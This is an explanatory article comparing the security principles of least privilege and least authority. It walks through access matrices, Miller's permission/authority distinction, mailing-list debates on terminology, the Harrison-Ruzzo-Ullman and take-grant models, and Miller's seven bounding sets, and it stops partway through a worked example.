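# Least privilege and least authority: what a program is permitted to do and what it can cause through other programs

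## The 1975 principle of least privilege and its two readings

Least privilege is the computer security principle that every program and every user should work with only the rights the job requires. Specialists still cite the wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper on protecting data on shared computers. A newer principle, least authority, limits everything a program can cause, including what other programs do in response to its requests. The two principles would require the same thing if programs never interacted, but nearly all programs do, and the requirements can then differ greatly.

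For example, an office computer might store employees' home addresses in a file, which staff update through a small form program. The operating system blocks the form program from opening the file, but the program can send messages to a records service, a background program that is allowed to write to the file. When an employee types a new address, the form program passes it to the service, which writes it to the file. The operating system's records give the form program no rights to the file, but someone watching the file would conclude that the program can change any address in it, as long as the service keeps carrying out its requests.

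### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral dissertation on how separately written programs can cooperate without harming one another, defines a subject as the smallest unit of computation on a system that can have its own access rights, and an object as the smallest thing to which a separate right can apply. Both depend on the system. A subject may be everything that runs under a given user's account on one machine and a single running program on another. An object may be a file, a page of memory or another subject. For example, the records service is a subject when it writes to the address file and an object when the form program sends it a message.

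Researchers set out the rights on a system in a table called the access matrix, which Miller credits to Butler Lampson's paper *Protection*, first published in 1971. Each row belongs to a subject and each column to an object, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object directly. With two subjects and three files, the office computer's matrix looks like this:

| | Address file | Salary file | Request log |
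|---|---|---|---|
| Form program | none | none | write |
| Records service | read, write | read | read |

Real systems rarely store the whole table, since most cells in a large one would be empty. They can instead store each column with its object, as an access control list. The address file then carries a list of the subjects that may use it, and the system looks up the name of whoever makes the request. Or each subject can hold its own row, as a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may use the object named on it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare checking an access control list to a shop clerk checking customers against a list of those with credit, and a capability to the key of a locked door.

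Access control lists and capabilities protect differently in several ways, as Lampson's paper points out. Readers often credit Lampson with the view that they are the same table divided in two directions, which Miller warns is a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder work through some of the differences with two users called Doe and Smith. Suppose Doe gives Smith a capability for a file and then remembers that the file contains something confidential. Smith may already have stored copies of the capability anywhere and given some to other people. In the simple version of the scheme, Doe cannot cancel the copies without destroying the file and has no easy way to find out who holds one. With an access control list, Doe removes Smith's name and Smith's next attempt to use the file fails. Lists are slower to check, because the system must search the list whenever someone asks for access, while a capability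 needs only a quick comparison. Saltzer and Schroeder say that most real systems of the time used both, with lists at the level where people set the rights and capabilities in the machinery underneath.

Neither form shows what happened to the address file. The table above has no column for the records service. Adding one, with "send request" in the form program's row, would show the first half of the route by which an address changes. The second half is what the service does when it receives a request, which is determined by the service's code and not recorded in any cell of the matrix.

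### The principle and the reasons for it

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about systems on which an intruder could well be a legitimate user. Testers had tried to penetrate many general-purpose systems, and in every case they found that a user could write a program to get at information without permission. Nobody had a complete method for building a large system free of such flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn from experience. They regarded these more as warnings than as absolute rules, and thought a design that violated one deserved a second look. Saltzer had published a list of five the year before, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders put a good deal of effort into security (Smith, *Security Design Principles*, 2012).

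Least privilege is the sixth of eight design principles in the 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems." The principle is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job."

Their main reason is that smaller sets of rights limit the damage from an accident or error, because a program can do harm only as far as its rights allow. The records service has the right to read the salary file but not to write to it, so an error in its code cannot corrupt the salaries stored there. Smaller sets of rights also reduce the number of ways privileged programs can interact, ideally to only those needed for correct operation, which makes unintended or improper uses of a right less likely.

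The third reason is that when somebody suspects a program has misused a right, an auditor has to examine every program that held it, and least privilege keeps that number small. The last reason is that if a system can separate its parts with "firewalls" (in the builder's sense, as network firewalls came later), the principle supplies a rationale for where to put them. The paper gives the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example of the same idea.

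Counting only direct rights makes the argument from auditing look stronger than it is. Suppose an employee's address changes to that of a stranger. The records service is the only program in the table with the right to write to the address file, but it may have worked as intended and recorded a false address sent by the form program. The auditor must then also examine the form program and anything that could have given it the false address. Auditing is reduced as much as Saltzer and Schroeder suggest only where the programs that hold rights do not use them at the request of others.

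### What counts as a privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder never define "privilege." It is not among the thirty entries in their glossary, so readers have to infer its meaning from context.

Much of the evidence favours direct permission. The glossary defines a domain as the set of objects that a principal (the user or other party accountable for a program's actions) may currently access "directly". It defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. In the body of the paper, "privileged" has one precise technical use, in the term "privileged state bit". This processor switch must be on before a program may load the registers that determine which part of memory it can reach, so it governs what the running program may do itself. The paper also states explicitly that its emphasis is on direct access, such as loading a value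 from memory or storing one there. It contrasts this with indirect access, as when a program asks a database system for the average of a set of numbers that the program supposedly cannot read.

The 1975 paper uses "authority" to mean ordinary rights, so the word does not settle which reading is intended. In its airline example, a reservation agent has authority to make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent has the further authority to print the passenger list for a flight. The airline withholds the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. A reservation agent's own rights do not determine whether a boarding agent would read him the list over the telephone, and the example does not address that possibility.

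Saltzer and Schroeder, however, call this restriction perhaps the chief defect of their approach, which builds up from the machinery of example systems, because they see no conceptual reason to distinguish direct from indirect access. They keep the two apart because the detailed mechanics usually differ, and they refer readers to Lampson's paper for the beginnings of a message-based model without the distinction.

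The principle's stated purpose, which is primarily to limit the damage from accident and error, also counts against the narrow reading. If a fault in the form program garbles every address that passes through it, the records service will write garbled addresses into the file. The employees are no better off than if the form program had been allowed to write to the file and had done the damage itself. If the principle didn't cover this case, it would leave out a large part of the damage it is meant to limit.

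Two other passages cover more than the rights a subject currently holds, but less than its total effect. In one, Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is "any way" that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether he is on the list of authorised users, whether he may change that list, whether he may change the rule about who can change it, and so on upwards. Working out who could ever gain access is a substantial problem in itself. However, these checks concern only whether O'Hara has or could obtain permission himself, and so leave out the possibility that a colleague reads file X and tells him what is in it.

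The other passage describes a manager who wants only employees with a need to know to have access to information about a new product, which the paper describes as applying the principle of least privilege. The manager worries that an employee with proper access might open the information to someone else by editing an access control list. Here too the principle covers how rights can spread as well as the rights people currently hold.

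### Protected subsystems

The 1975 paper already describes a construction for which the two readings differ, the protected subsystem. This is a collection of programs and data that other programs cannot read or alter, and can only call at entry points its designer has chosen. The designer gives callers only an "enter" permission, which lets them start the subsystem's program at its proper beginning. When they do, the processor switches to the subsystem's own set of rights. The switch gives the subsystem's programs access to the data while they run, without giving the caller access.

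Saltzer and Schroeder introduce the idea to allow rules that plain permissions cannot express. An owner may want to allow access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, permit a change only if two users agree to it, or release the average of the values in a file while withholding the individual figures. Their fullest example is an instructor's grade book, which is accessed through three programs. The first, which any student may call, returns the caller's own grade for an assignment or the distribution of all the grades. The second, for the teaching assistants, adds new grades but prevents changes to grades already entered. The third, for the instructor alone, reads or writes anything in the record.

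The student holds a single permission, to enter the first program, which looks like the smallest possible set of privileges. Suppose a careless programmer rewrites that program so that it returns the grade of any student the caller names. Every cell of the access matrix stays the same, but each student can now read the whole class's grades. The system complies with least privilege as well as it did before if privileges are only direct permissions, but it no longer complies if they include what the student can learn by calling the program.

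Even a program that works as designed can reveal more than its designer intended. Suppose the records service will report the average salary to any program that asks. With ten employees, the average is 50,000. An eleventh arrives, nobody else's pay changes, and the average becomes 51,000. Total pay has risen from 500,000 to 561,000, so the newcomer earns 61,000. The form program can work this out without any right to read the salary file. Saltzer and Schroeder note that controls that depend on the content of data raise the question of what someone could learn from statistical tests without direct access to the data, but they leave the subject to other researchers.

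In one place, Saltzer and Schroeder apply least privilege by name to a subsystem of this kind, the program that waits at an unused terminal for somebody to log in. In the simpler of their two designs, this program starts with a capability for the table of users, through which it can reach every user's catalogue of files. In the other design, it holds only a permission to enter each user's domain, and the entry point is a program that demands proof of identity before doing anything else. They judge the second design to be "in better accord with the principle of least privilege."

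This verdict is consistent with both readings. The log-in program has fewer direct rights than before, which satisfies the narrow reading. But permission to enter another program would give little protection if that program let everyone through, and the paper specifies that the permission leads only to a program that checks identity. The argument therefore depends on how that program behaves, which a count of permissions would not include. On balance, the 1975 paper defines its terms for direct permission but justifies its principle by total effect.

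### Later definitions

Least privilege is among the more widely accepted of the eight principles. Smith reviewed twelve security textbooks from the preceding ten years and found that almost all of them recognised it, usually under that name, while economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer played a central role in practice. His examples are the `sudo` command in Unix and User Account Control in Windows, both of which let a person take on an administrator's rights briefly, for one task. His textbook's version of the principle asks for "the minimum number of privileges" that people or other entities need for their role. Taken literally, that wording measures privilege by counting permissions, so a program whose only right was to send orders to an all-powerful service would count as having very little privilege.

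The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security requirements for federal agencies and their contractors, also defines least privilege in terms closer to direct permission. Its *least privilege* entry gives three wordings. Under one, from a 2015 glossary for national security systems, a system should restrict the "access privileges" of users, and of processes running for them, to what their assigned tasks require. The other two come from NIST's current catalogue of security controls and its requirements for contractors, and differ only in word order. Under both, each entity should get the minimum system resources and authorizations it needs to perform its function.

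All three wordings describe rights that somebody grants. An administrator can grant the form program the right to send messages to the records service, but nobody grants the change to the address file, which results from what the service does with those messages. The last two wordings apply the principle to the design of a whole "security architecture", which could be stretched to cover the combined behaviour of the parts, but the natural sense is direct permission. The wordings probably focus on direct permission partly because it is easier to check. An auditor can look up a grant, whereas finding out what a program can cause through other programs requires reading the code of those programs. The exact phrasing deserves only limited weight, since NIST's *Glossary*, which collects the wordings, cautions readers against treating its entries in general as "official" or "preferred" definitions.

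Miller called the 1975 paper a wonder of clear writing but found its principle of least privilege unclear. He wrote that the principle might mean "least permission" or "least authority", and he thought the difference between the two was "enormous". Permission is the right to act on an object directly, while authority includes the effects that a subject can cause through others.

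## Permission and authority defined

A permission in Miller's sense lets a subject invoke an object's behaviour, for example by writing to a file or sending a program a message. Authority includes the effects a subject can cause by using its permissions, so permission to write to a file normally brings authority to change it. It also includes effects the subject can cause through other programs, as long as the system permits the interactions that lead to them.

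Miller draws permissions as an access graph, a diagram with an arrow from each subject to every object it may invoke. A read-only right to a file appears as an arrow to a separate object that answers only read requests. Like the access matrix, the graph shows permissions at a given moment but not what programs do when they receive requests. Miller argues that authority is what people care about, whether they want programs to cooperate or want to limit the harm programs can do.

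### Bob, Alice and the password file

Miller's example concerns `/etc/passwd`, the file in which a Unix system lists its user accounts. He gives subjects human names, so Alice and Bob could be two running programs, or everything that runs under two users' accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not. Bob still has authority to write to it if he has permission to talk to Alice and she chooses to write any text he asks for. Miller calls Alice Bob's proxy. An administrator could end Bob's authority by removing Alice's permission to write to the file, removing Bob's permission to talk to her, or getting her to stop writing what he asks for.

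The most obvious step is to block Bob's messages to Alice, which leaves her free to go on writing to the file for everyone else. This works only if Bob has no other way to influence Alice. *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007), a doctoral thesis on how authority spreads between programs, gives an example in which Alice has permission to read from Bob and to draw on the screen. Alice reads instructions from Bob and draws what they describe. Bob has no permission to send Alice anything, yet he controls the screen as fully as if he had permission to use it. Similarly, blocking Bob's messages achieves nothing if Alice also collects text for the password file from a place where he can leave it. The administrator has to check what Alice reads as well as who may send her messages.

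Alternatively, the administrator could take away Alice's permission to write to the file. Bob still sends his request and Alice still tries to carry it out, but the operating system refuses. Bob has lost his authority, although his own row of the access matrix is unchanged. The administrator changed only Alice's row.

The remaining option is to change Alice's code so that Alice ignores Bob's requests. Bob can then no longer affect the file, although no permission in the matrix has changed. The programmer could instead have Alice accept only requests that concern Bob's own account. Bob would then keep authority over one line of the file and lose it over the rest, again with no change to the matrix.

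### A web server and its visitors

In *Permity*, Nicol (2026) proposed new names for permission and authority on cap-talk, a mailing list about capability systems. In the discussion that followed in August, Alan Karp gave the more familiar example of a web server and the file that holds a site's home page. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file, so someone who analyzed only permissions would conclude that the owner could safely keep secrets in it. However, when a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file and sends back the contents. The visitor has no permission to read the file but has the authority to see what is in it.

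Karp also pointed out that a subject's authority can change when an object it invokes behaves differently, even if the subject's permission stays the same. The careless rewrite of the grade-book program had this effect, and a faulty update to the web server could do the same by making the server send any file a visitor names. Neither change would appear in a log of changes to access rights, so anyone tracking authority has as much reason to follow updates to the server's software as edits to an access control list.

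Authority can also change without new code. Spiessens notes that the authority a read permission provides depends on what is in the file. If someone arranges for a program to copy a confidential file into a public one every night, everyone permitted to read the public file gains the authority to read the confidential one, even though neither file's access control list has changed.

Karp's example counts seeing a file's contents as an effect, but not every definition does. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) summarises a formal version of the two concepts that Miller later worked on with Sophia Drossopoulou and others. In that version, an object's current authority is the set of objects whose stored values could change as a result of a method call, meaning a request to run one of an object's procedures. Fetching a web page doesn't change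 the file, so the visitor would have no authority over it. This definition is suited to checking whether data could be corrupted, but checking whether a secret could get out requires Karp's broader sense, in which the effects include what the server sends to the visitor.

### Authority and paths in the access graph

What Bob can affect depends on what Alice's code does, as well as on the arrows of the access graph. One arrow leads from Bob to Alice and another from Alice to the password file, so the file is reachable from Bob. If Alice's programmer changes the code to ignore Bob, both arrows remain and the file is still reachable, but Bob can no longer affect it through Alice. In Nicol's thread, Miller gave "authority is about reachability" as an example of how even specialists misstate the idea.

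The office computer from the previous section has a path of the same kind. The form program may send messages to the records service, and the records service may read the salary file. If the service's replies never depend on the file's contents, the form program gets no information about salaries, even though the graph contains a path between the two. Whether salary information can reach the form program along this path depends on the records service's code.

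Following arrows can also miss authority that exists. In Spiessens's screen example, Alice has one arrow to Bob and another to the screen, but no arrow leaves Bob. A search that followed arrows forward from Bob would find nothing he could affect, even though he decides what appears on the screen. To find this authority, the search would have to treat a permission to read as a way for the thing read to influence the reader.

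### "May do" and "can do"

Nicol started the discussion because he found "permission" and "authority" nearly synonymous in ordinary English. He defined authority as the effects an actor can cause, and permission as the effects a controlling policy allows the actor to cause. He suggested the blend "permity", with "dry permity" for what the machinery makes possible and "wet permity" for what people allow. Later he restated the contrast as "can do" against "may do". For example, a customer in a shop can buy or steal things, but may only buy them.

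Karp accepted this definition of authority but rejected the definition of permission. He defined permission as the ability to invoke something, which, like authority, is a fact about how the system works. In his web server example, the site's owner wants visitors to see the home page, so under Nicol's definition a visitor has permission to see it. Under Karp's definition, which is also Miller's, the visitor has no permission to read the file and sees the page through the server. Nicol distinguishes what the owner allows from what the system makes possible, while Miller distinguishes what a subject does itself from what it causes through others. Both distinctions are useful, and neither can replace the other. For example, a program can go beyond its owner's wishes by misusing its own permission, with no other program involved.

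Rob Meijer's example of a borrowed car illustrates both distinctions. Meijer gives a friend permission to borrow his car. The friend thereby gains the authority to drive his pregnant wife to hospital, which Meijer intends. He also gains the authority to drive the car into a canal, which Meijer does not intend but has no technical means to prevent once he hands over the keys. The friend's authority includes both, and the second is excess authority because it goes beyond what Meijer wanted. Miller praised the example and used the same idea to correct Nicol's account of the confused deputy, a program that misuses its own permissions at someone else's request. He described the confused deputy as one of many ways that actual authority can exceed intended authority.

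Matt Rice had a different objection, that people would read "does not have permission but does have authority" as a contradiction, because having authority suggests that somebody has authorised it. He preferred to say that the visitor has the "ability" to see the file, which doesn't imply approval. Karp agreed that the link between "authority" and "authorized" was a problem, but the people he was dealing with already confused permission with authority, and he saw no opportunity to change the terms. Chip Morningstar mentioned a precedent from aerospace engineering, where "control authority" means the capacity of an engine or a wing surface to make the vehicle respond to the pilot, and doesn't imply approval.

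Miller defended the terms "permission" and "authority". He compared them to heat and temperature, which people long treated as one cloud of ideas, getting results that seemed inconsistent until they separated the two. He thinks most security specialists are still at that stage with permission and authority. He believes the difficulty is that the audience doesn't yet have the distinction in mind, and that the existing terms are good enough words for it. He has invested a lot in them and will keep using them until he sees a compelling argument against them.

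The comparison with heat is a reason for having two terms, but not for choosing these two, and Rice objected to the word "authority". A newcomer who hears that an attacker has "authority" over a file may well think that someone approved it. But the phrase "least authority" and decades of writing depend on the existing usage, so changing it would also cause problems. The participants moved closer together without fully agreeing. Nicol gave up "permity" and was happy for people to say "may do" and "can do" wherever they needed to be clear. Rice suggested keeping "authority" and dividing it into authorised and unauthorised kinds, but said he did not feel strongly enough to press the point.

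*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a security company, deals with the problem by defining authority as a power over outcomes that "does not imply legitimacy". Miller's definition requires the same sense of the word. Bob has authority to change the password file if he can change it, whether or not he should be able to.

### Effects outside the system's rules

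Miller's use of "authority" is slightly narrower than "can do" because it includes only overt effects, which subjects bring about through operations that the system's rules provide for. A covert channel is a route for information that the rules do not provide. Suppose an administrator blocks all communication between the records service and the form program, but both run on the same processor. The service could signal a 1 by working the processor hard for a second and a 0 by staying idle for a second. The form program could then receive the salary file one bit at a time by timing its own work. Information can also leak through a side channel without any attempt to send it, for instance if the service took longer over larger salaries.

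Miller sets aside both kinds of channel. He reasons that models, specifications and correct programs deal only with overt causation, and his dissertation examines models, not the machines that run them. This keeps the definition manageable, because almost anything on a shared computer can affect the timing of almost anything else. But it also means that an analysis may correctly show that the records service has no authority to tell the form program about salaries, while the salaries leak through timing on the actual computer. Spiessens writes that untrusted programs can use covert channels in most actual software systems, and that one of the formal models he builds on therefore cannot safely estimate how far information spreads.

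In a capability system, a subject cannot obtain a capability by learning about it, so a timing signal can leak information about a capability but cannot transfer it. The signal can still cause damage if the receiving program acts on it. Suppose Alice's code monitors the processor's speed and writes to the password file whatever text Bob encodes by varying that speed. Bob can then change the file even though the administrator has blocked his messages. Under Miller's definition, this would not be authority, because Bob and Alice are not relying on the system's overt rules. It would be authority under Nicol's definition, which depends on what is physically possible.

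### Whether permission can exceed authority

Miller told Nicol that permission never exceeds authority. By this claim, anyone who may write to a file can also change it. Miller's dissertation has a version of the claim in a table that lists the permissions a subject eventually gains as a subset of the authority it eventually has. Rice, however, described systems in which a subject has permission to do something but cannot reach the resources it needs to do it. He compared this to a green traffic light at a raised drawbridge.

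Suppose a file's access control list lists Bob as someone who may write to it, but the operating system blocks him from opening the folder that contains it. All his attempts to write to the file fail. If the entry on the list is a permission, Bob has permission to write to the file without the authority to change it.

It is doubtful that Bob has a permission under Miller's definition, because a permission lets a subject invoke the object's behaviour, and the system's rules taken together do not let Bob do that. His entry on the list is only part of what he would need. In the capability systems that Miller mainly writes about, this case cannot arise, because a reference to an object indivisibly combines a way of naming the object, the permission to use it and the means of doing so.

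Spiessens agrees about capability systems but uses "permission" more loosely for other systems. He distinguishes permission from access, the ability to use a permission. In a general protection system, a record that Alice may write to Bob means only that she is allowed to, and she "may still have to locate" him. In his usage, Bob has a permission for the file in the locked folder but no access to it, and Rice's case is a real exception to Miller's rule.

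A usable permission can also have no effect. Spiessens observes that in most protection systems a permission guarantees some minimum effect, such as getting the contents of a file. In an object-capability system, where the only permission is to invoke an object, the permission guarantees no effect. The object that receives the request completely controls what happens next, and its programmer can make it do nothing. Miller's claim holds in this case only if delivering a request counts as an effect, even when the receiving object ignores it.

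Koepe gives a short program in which one object has authority without permission and another has permission without authority. An object called `a` stores a number. Object `b` has a reference to `a` and a method that adds one to the number. Object `d` has a reference only to `b`, and its method calls `b`'s, so `d` can change the number without permission for `a`. Object `c` has a reference to `a`, but its method is empty. Koepe concludes that `c` has permission for `a` without authority over it.

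The conclusion about `c` depends on treating its own code as fixed. In the password file example, Miller takes Alice's code as given but leaves open what Bob might ask for. If we likewise leave open what code `c` runs, `c` could use its reference to change the number. This approach is usually more useful in security, where people want to know how much damage a program could do if it contained an error, an attacker took it over, or someone later replaced its code.

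Miller's claim therefore holds for permission and authority as he defines them, as long as a delivered request counts as an effect and nothing is assumed about the subject's own behaviour. But it does not hold for access control lists in practice. Someone who reads the lists to learn what Bob can do may find entries that Bob cannot use, and will find no entry for what he can do through Alice.

### Permission depends on the level of description

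Miller adds that permission is relative to a frame of reference, whereas authority is "invariant". He uses "frame of reference" to mean a boundary between a platform, which sets the rules, and the subjects that run on it under those rules. Computers have many such boundaries, one on top of another. A program that is a subject on one platform can be the platform for other subjects.

An ordinary change of address on the office computer crosses several of these boundaries, because the records service writes to the address file, which the operating system stores on a disk. The table describes the change at three levels.

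| Level | What makes the rules | Objects | What has permission to make the change | Can the form program cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | The disk's hardware | Numbered blocks of data | The operating system | Yes, through the records service and the operating system |
| Operating system | The operating system | Files | The records service | Yes, through the records service |
| Application | The records service | Employees' addresses | The form program | Yes, directly |

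At the level of the disk, there are no files or separate programs, only blocks of data and an operating system that may overwrite them. The records service has no permissions at this level. It can change a block only by asking the operating system to write to the address file, and the operating system then works out which block to overwrite. One level up, the rules include how the operating system handles files, so the service's ability to change the file counts as a permission. The form program still has no permissions. At the application level, the service's own behaviour defines the rules, and the form program may invoke the "change an address" operation directly.

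Miller writes that the authority programs manage at one level becomes "the permissions manipulated by the primitives" of the next platform up. The form program therefore has permission to change an address at the level of the records service, but not at the level of the operating system. A reviewer who counts permissions will get a different answer at each level. The last column is "yes" at every level because the employee's address changes on the disk however someone describes the event.

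"Invariant" here means that authority stays the same from one description to another. Authority can still change over time, for example if a new version of the records service takes the form program's authority away. Analysts working at different levels can also reach different estimates of it. An analyst at the application level takes the service's rules for granted, perhaps from a manual that says the form program may change only the address of the employee who is logged in. If the service's code fails to check who is logged in, the form program has authority over every address in the file. An analyst who treats the service as one more program and reads its code can find the missing check, but one who relies on the manual will not.

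## How authority can be bounded in advance

Before an administrator lets Bob send messages to Alice, it helps to know what Bob might eventually do as a result. He might obtain further permissions, or cause effects through Alice without obtaining any. Nobody can predict in general exactly what programs will do, so researchers calculate bounds, which are sets that include everything Bob could do and possibly some things he couldn't. If the password file is outside a bound on what Bob can affect, the administrator knows that Bob cannot change it, but a file inside the bound is not necessarily one he can change.

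### Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's safety problem

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether a subject could ever obtain a new permission. Their model is an access matrix with a fixed list of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a short sequence of operations. These operations can enter or delete a right in a cell, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, the command that lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it checks for "own" in the owner's cell and, if it is there, enters "read" in the other person's cell.

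The safety problem is to decide, from a starting matrix and a list of commands, whether a given subject could ever acquire a given right to a given object. Subjects may run the commands in any order, so the answer has to cover every sequence. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the problem for every system. Commands can create new subjects without limit, so the matrix can grow and act as a computer's memory. A designer could therefore write commands that imitate any computation and grant the right only if the computation finishes. Deciding whether the system is safe would then mean deciding whether the computation finishes, and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can do this for every computation.

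Despite this result, someone can still prove that one particular system is safe, or find an algorithm that decides safety for a whole class of systems. Miller notes that people often take the result to mean that the safety of a system can never be decided. Harrison and colleagues had warned against that reading by comparing protection systems to grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people still write grammars for programming languages and prove them unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they admitted that these systems were "not terribly realistic". The restriction excludes even their own command for creating a file, which both creates the file and makes the creator its owner.

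Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about how hard it is to decide safety for these one-operation systems. The proof wrongly assumed that only the gradual accumulation of rights mattered. Miller says the 1976 paper's main result shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable. He also cites proofs that safety is decidable for at least three protection systems.

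Even where safety is decidable, the answer covers only permissions. Harrison and colleagues left out what programs compute because they were interested only in who has what access to which objects. They modeled one kind of indirect access: a subject with an "indirect" right to a second subject may read whatever the second may read. Their command for this gives the first subject a read right and immediately deletes it, so the indirect access appears briefly in the matrix as a permission. But this works only if the system has a formal rule for indirect access. Without one, a system can be safe by their definition even though Bob can change the password file through Alice.

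### The take-grant model

The take-grant model, introduced by Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder in 1976, makes the safety problem easy by fixing the rules in advance. A graph represents the system, with arrows labelled by rights such as "read" and "write". Two further rights, "take" and "grant", control how rights spread. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, gives four rules:

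- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can copy any right which that thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it a copy of any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds.

Rights can spread further under these rules than the arrows suggest. Suppose Abel has the take right over Baker and the right to read a file. Baker wants to read the file too, but has no take right over Abel, and Abel has no grant right over Baker. They can get round this in four steps:

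1. Baker creates a new object, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Abel takes the grant right over this object from Baker.
3. Abel grants the object the right to read the file.
4. Baker takes that right from the object.

If two subjects cooperate, a take or grant arrow between them lets rights pass in both directions. A group of subjects connected by such arrows is called an island, and any right that one member holds is available to all the others. Rights can also pass between islands along bridges, which are certain paths through objects. To determine whether a subject could obtain a right, an algorithm looks for a suitable chain of islands and bridges leading to someone who already holds it. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create new objects without limit.

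### De jure and de facto transfer

The four rules show who could obtain the right to read a file, but someone without that right may still learn what the file contains. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) therefore distinguishes two ways of acquiring information. In de jure acquisition, a user reads the information using his own right to read it. In de facto acquisition, the information reaches him, usually with other people's help, and he may never have the right to read the original.

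In one example, Baker and Charlie can each read from and write to a shared mailbox, but only Charlie can read File 3. Baker asks Charlie to copy File 3 into the mailbox and then reads the copy. This is not quite as good as the right to read File 3, because Baker depends on Charlie to make a complete and accurate copy, and later changes to the file won't appear in the copy.

The two kinds of transfer can also combine. Suppose Abel has the take right over Baker and uses it to obtain Baker's right to read the mailbox. Charlie then copies File 3 into the mailbox, perhaps believing that only Baker will see it, but Abel reads it too. If an administrator checked only who could obtain the right to read File 3, they would miss both Baker and Abel.

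Bishop and Snyder added four de facto rules to the model. In the table, information passes from z to x by way of y.

| Rule | Rights needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Post | x may read y, and z may write to y | z leaves the information in y, where x reads it |
| Pass | y may read z and write to x | y copies the information from z to x |
| Spy | x may read y, and y may read z | y reads the information from z, and x reads it from y |
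| Find | z may write to y, and y may write to x | z writes the information to y, which writes it to x |

Only subjects can read or write, because objects in this model are passive. Each time a rule applies, the analyst draws a dashed arrow from x to z, and later steps can use this arrow as if it were a read right. Information can therefore travel through a long chain of subjects, but it cannot cross two objects in a row, because neither can copy anything to the other. An algorithm can again find all possible transfers in time proportional to the size of the graph, even when rights and information both move. Swapping "read" and "write" in the rules gives a test for whether a subject can send information into an object, which is closer to the question whether Bob can change the password file.

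Bishop and Snyder use "authority" for direct rights, which Miller calls permissions. Miller adapted their distinction, which concerned the movement of information, to describe access to objects.

Bishop and Snyder's analysis assumes that every subject cooperates perfectly in spreading information. They thought this assumption might be prudent but was perhaps not very realistic, and they suggested two ways to relax it. An analyst could assume that the owners of the information refuse to help while everyone else cooperates, or could count how many conspirators a transfer would need, since a large conspiracy is harder to arrange.

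The model can partly account for what a program does, because the analyst chooses whether to treat the program as a subject or an object. Bishop and Snyder say that a program known not to spread information might count as a passive object. However, this choice is too crude for the office computer's records service, which changes addresses on request but never reveals salaries. If the service is a subject, the analyst would wrongly conclude from the pass rule that the form program could learn the salaries. If the service is an object, it and the address file form a barrier, and the analyst would miss the form program's power to change addresses.

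### Miller's seven sets

Miller defines seven sets that describe what a subject may invoke or affect, four concerning permissions and three concerning authority. A topology-based bound uses only the access graph and the rules for changing it. A behaviour-based bound also uses what the analyst knows about some programs' behaviour.

| Set | What it contains | How hard it is to calculate | Safe to rely on? |
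|---|---|---|---|
| CP, current permissions | What Bob may invoke now | Trivial | No |
| EP, eventual permissions | What Bob will ever be permitted to invoke | Intractable | No |
| BP | Behaviour-based bound on EP | "Interesting" | No |
| TP | Topology-based bound on EP | Easy | No |
| EA, eventual authority | What Bob can ever affect, directly or through others | Intractable | Yes |
| BA | Behaviour-based bound on EA | "Interesting" | Yes |
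| TA | Topology-based bound on EA | Easy | Yes |

The sets are related as follows, where X ⊆ Y means that everything in X is also in Y:

- CP ⊆ EP ⊆ BP ⊆ TP
- EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA
- EP ⊆ EA, BP ⊆ BA and TP ⊆ TA

The first two lines go from the exact sets to looser bounds that use less information. The third line holds if a delivered request counts as an effect.

Miller imagines deciding whether to adopt a policy when Bob must never be able to access an object called Carol. A test is unsafe if it can approve a policy that lets Bob access Carol. Tests based on any of the four permission sets are unsafe, because the sets leave out access through Alice. Even someone who knew EP exactly, and so knew every permission Bob would ever hold, could approve a policy that lets him access Carol through Alice.

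EA would give the right answer, but it depends on everything the programs will do. For example, suppose Alice's code searches for a solution to an equation and will write Bob's text to the password file if it finds one. The file is in EA only if the equation has a solution, and the analyst may have no way to determine whether it does.

TA is easy to calculate, and any object outside it is beyond Bob's reach. But calculating TA means assuming every program is hostile, so an analyst who relies on it will reject many acceptable policies. Miller thinks this has misled researchers who claimed to prove that capability systems could not enforce certain policies, because their proofs ignored programs written to enforce them. He recommends BA, which he describes as the smallest of the seven sets that is both safe and possible to calculate.

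To calculate BA, the analyst must choose which programs to depend on. Miller calls these the reliance set. Adding a program to the set can tighten the bound, but the bound then also depends on the analyst understanding that program correctly. If the reliance set is empty, BA is no tighter than TA. Code whose behaviour nobody can check, including AI agents driven by language models, has to stay outside the set.

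### A worked example

Suppose Bob may call Alice, and Alice may write to a log, L, and a password file, P. Nobody in the model can change anyone's permissions. The analyst has checked Alice's code, which adds to L any text Bob sends her. It writes to P only on a fixed schedule, which no message can alter. The example counts only the power to change an object, and delivering a message to Alice counts as changing her.

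Bob currently has permission to invoke only Alice, so CP is {Alice}. Permissions never change, so EP, BP and TP are also {Alice}. A test based on any of these would suggest that Bob cannot affect L, although he can add text to it at any time.

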